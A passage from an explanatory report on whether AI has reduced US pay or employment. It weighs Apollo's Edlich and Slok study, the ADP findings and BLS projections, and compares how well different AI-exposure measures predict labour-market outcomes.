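The asset manager Apollo concluded instead that AI has reduced pay but not employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) combined Anthropic's occupation scores with the BLS's annual data on jobs and wages from 2015 to 2025. They compared occupations scoring at least 50 percent, which employ 5.8 million people, with all others, before and after the start of 2023.

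Since 2023, average real pay in exposed occupations has been about 6.5 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with pay in other occupations. The paper presents this, its main result, as 6.7 percent lower real wage growth, but the calculation uses the level of pay, not its growth rate, so the result is better read as a one-off gap.

The finding of "no detectable effect" on employment leaves open both a serious decline and healthy growth. The central estimate is a fall of about 6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 21 percent to a rise of about 11 percent.

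Results for smaller groups of occupations look unreliable. Edlich and Slok estimate that pay fell by 24.3 percent in exposed service occupations, but they warn that the sample is small. Their figures also imply that employment in these occupations fell by about 27 percent, which is statistically significant even though the overall effect isn't. Losses that large in both pay and jobs would be remarkable after only three years, so a few unusual occupations may be responsible.

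Apollo's pay result also conflicts with the ADP records, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. The ADP figures exclude bonuses, commissions and overtime, so employers may have cut those instead. A drop in junior hiring can't explain Apollo's result, because having fewer low-paid workers would raise an occupation's average pay.

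Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the aftermath of the pandemic could explain some of the difference. If labour shortages pushed up wages in restaurants and warehouses, office pay would have fallen behind even without AI. They also matched only 321 of roughly 800 occupations. Apollo is an investment manager, not a neutral statistical agency, but it used public data, so other researchers can check the calculation.

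The BLS does not appear to have published job counts grouped by its own exposure categories. Average employment in the 321 occupations that Edlich and Slok matched, both exposed and unexposed, rose by about 4 percent between 2022 and 2024, according to BLS counts. Bloomberg Tax reported heavy losses in exposed jobs, but its report covered only 18 occupations, so it does not contradict this increase.

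### Why a projection is not an outcome

The BLS also projects slightly weaker growth for occupations with higher Anthropic scores, by 0.6 points for every 10 points of exposure, but the projections could be wrong. Massenkoff and McCrory note that past BLS projections usually got the direction right but were little more accurate than extending earlier trends. Suppose an occupation has been shrinking since 2010 because companies replaced paper forms with websites. The BLS would probably project a further decline. If the remaining work is typing and checking text, people may also use Claude for much of it. The occupation would then have a high score and a weak projection even if nobody had lost a job to AI.

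### Whether any measure predicts better than the others

Nobody appears to have tested the five measures against the same employment data. OpenAI's groups and Anthropic's scores have each been tested against labour-market outcomes in published work, but the two tests cover different periods and compare different workers. No such test appears to exist for the BLS categories, McKinsey's estimates or Digital Planet's projections.

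The ADP study comes closest to comparing the measures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other exposure measures, including Felten's scores and Microsoft's Copilot scores. Each time, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one set of ratings, but it gives little reason to prefer any of them. Several of these scores are used in the BLS categories or Digital Planet's exposure score, though those combined measures could perform differently.

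Measures that rank occupations similarly should give similar results. Edlich and Slok report correlations of 0.55 to 0.65 between Anthropic's scores and four older measures. To find out which measure predicts best, researchers would have to focus on the occupations where the measures disagree, but those occupations may have too few young workers to give a clear answer.

One result favours part of Anthropic's approach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Claude records to measure separately how much people use AI for an occupation's tasks, how often that use automates the work, and how often it assists the worker. When they considered all three together, only automation clearly predicted lower employment among the youngest workers. A one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with a fall of about 10 percent. For workers over 40, assistance was associated with slightly higher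 employment.

This supports Anthropic's decision to give automated use more weight than assistance, and it is a reason to doubt measures that ignore the difference, such as the BLS categories and OpenAI's realized exposure. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the records underlying Anthropic's scores, not the scores themselves.

None of these tests is a true forecast. Anthropic's scores use records from August and November 2025, while the employment changes began in late 2022. Companies that had already stopped hiring junior staff may have then used Claude to do the work, so the scores may partly reflect the earlier decline. A fair test would fix every measure's scores today and compare them with later changes in employment.

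Outsiders could already start such a test with the BLS categories and Anthropic's scores, which are public. OpenAI and McKinsey would first have to publish more detail. Digital Planet's projections would be the easiest to prove wrong, because they give a number and a deadline. If most writers' and authors' jobs still exist in March 2031, the projected loss of 57 percent will have been too high, unless new work has replaced the jobs lost.
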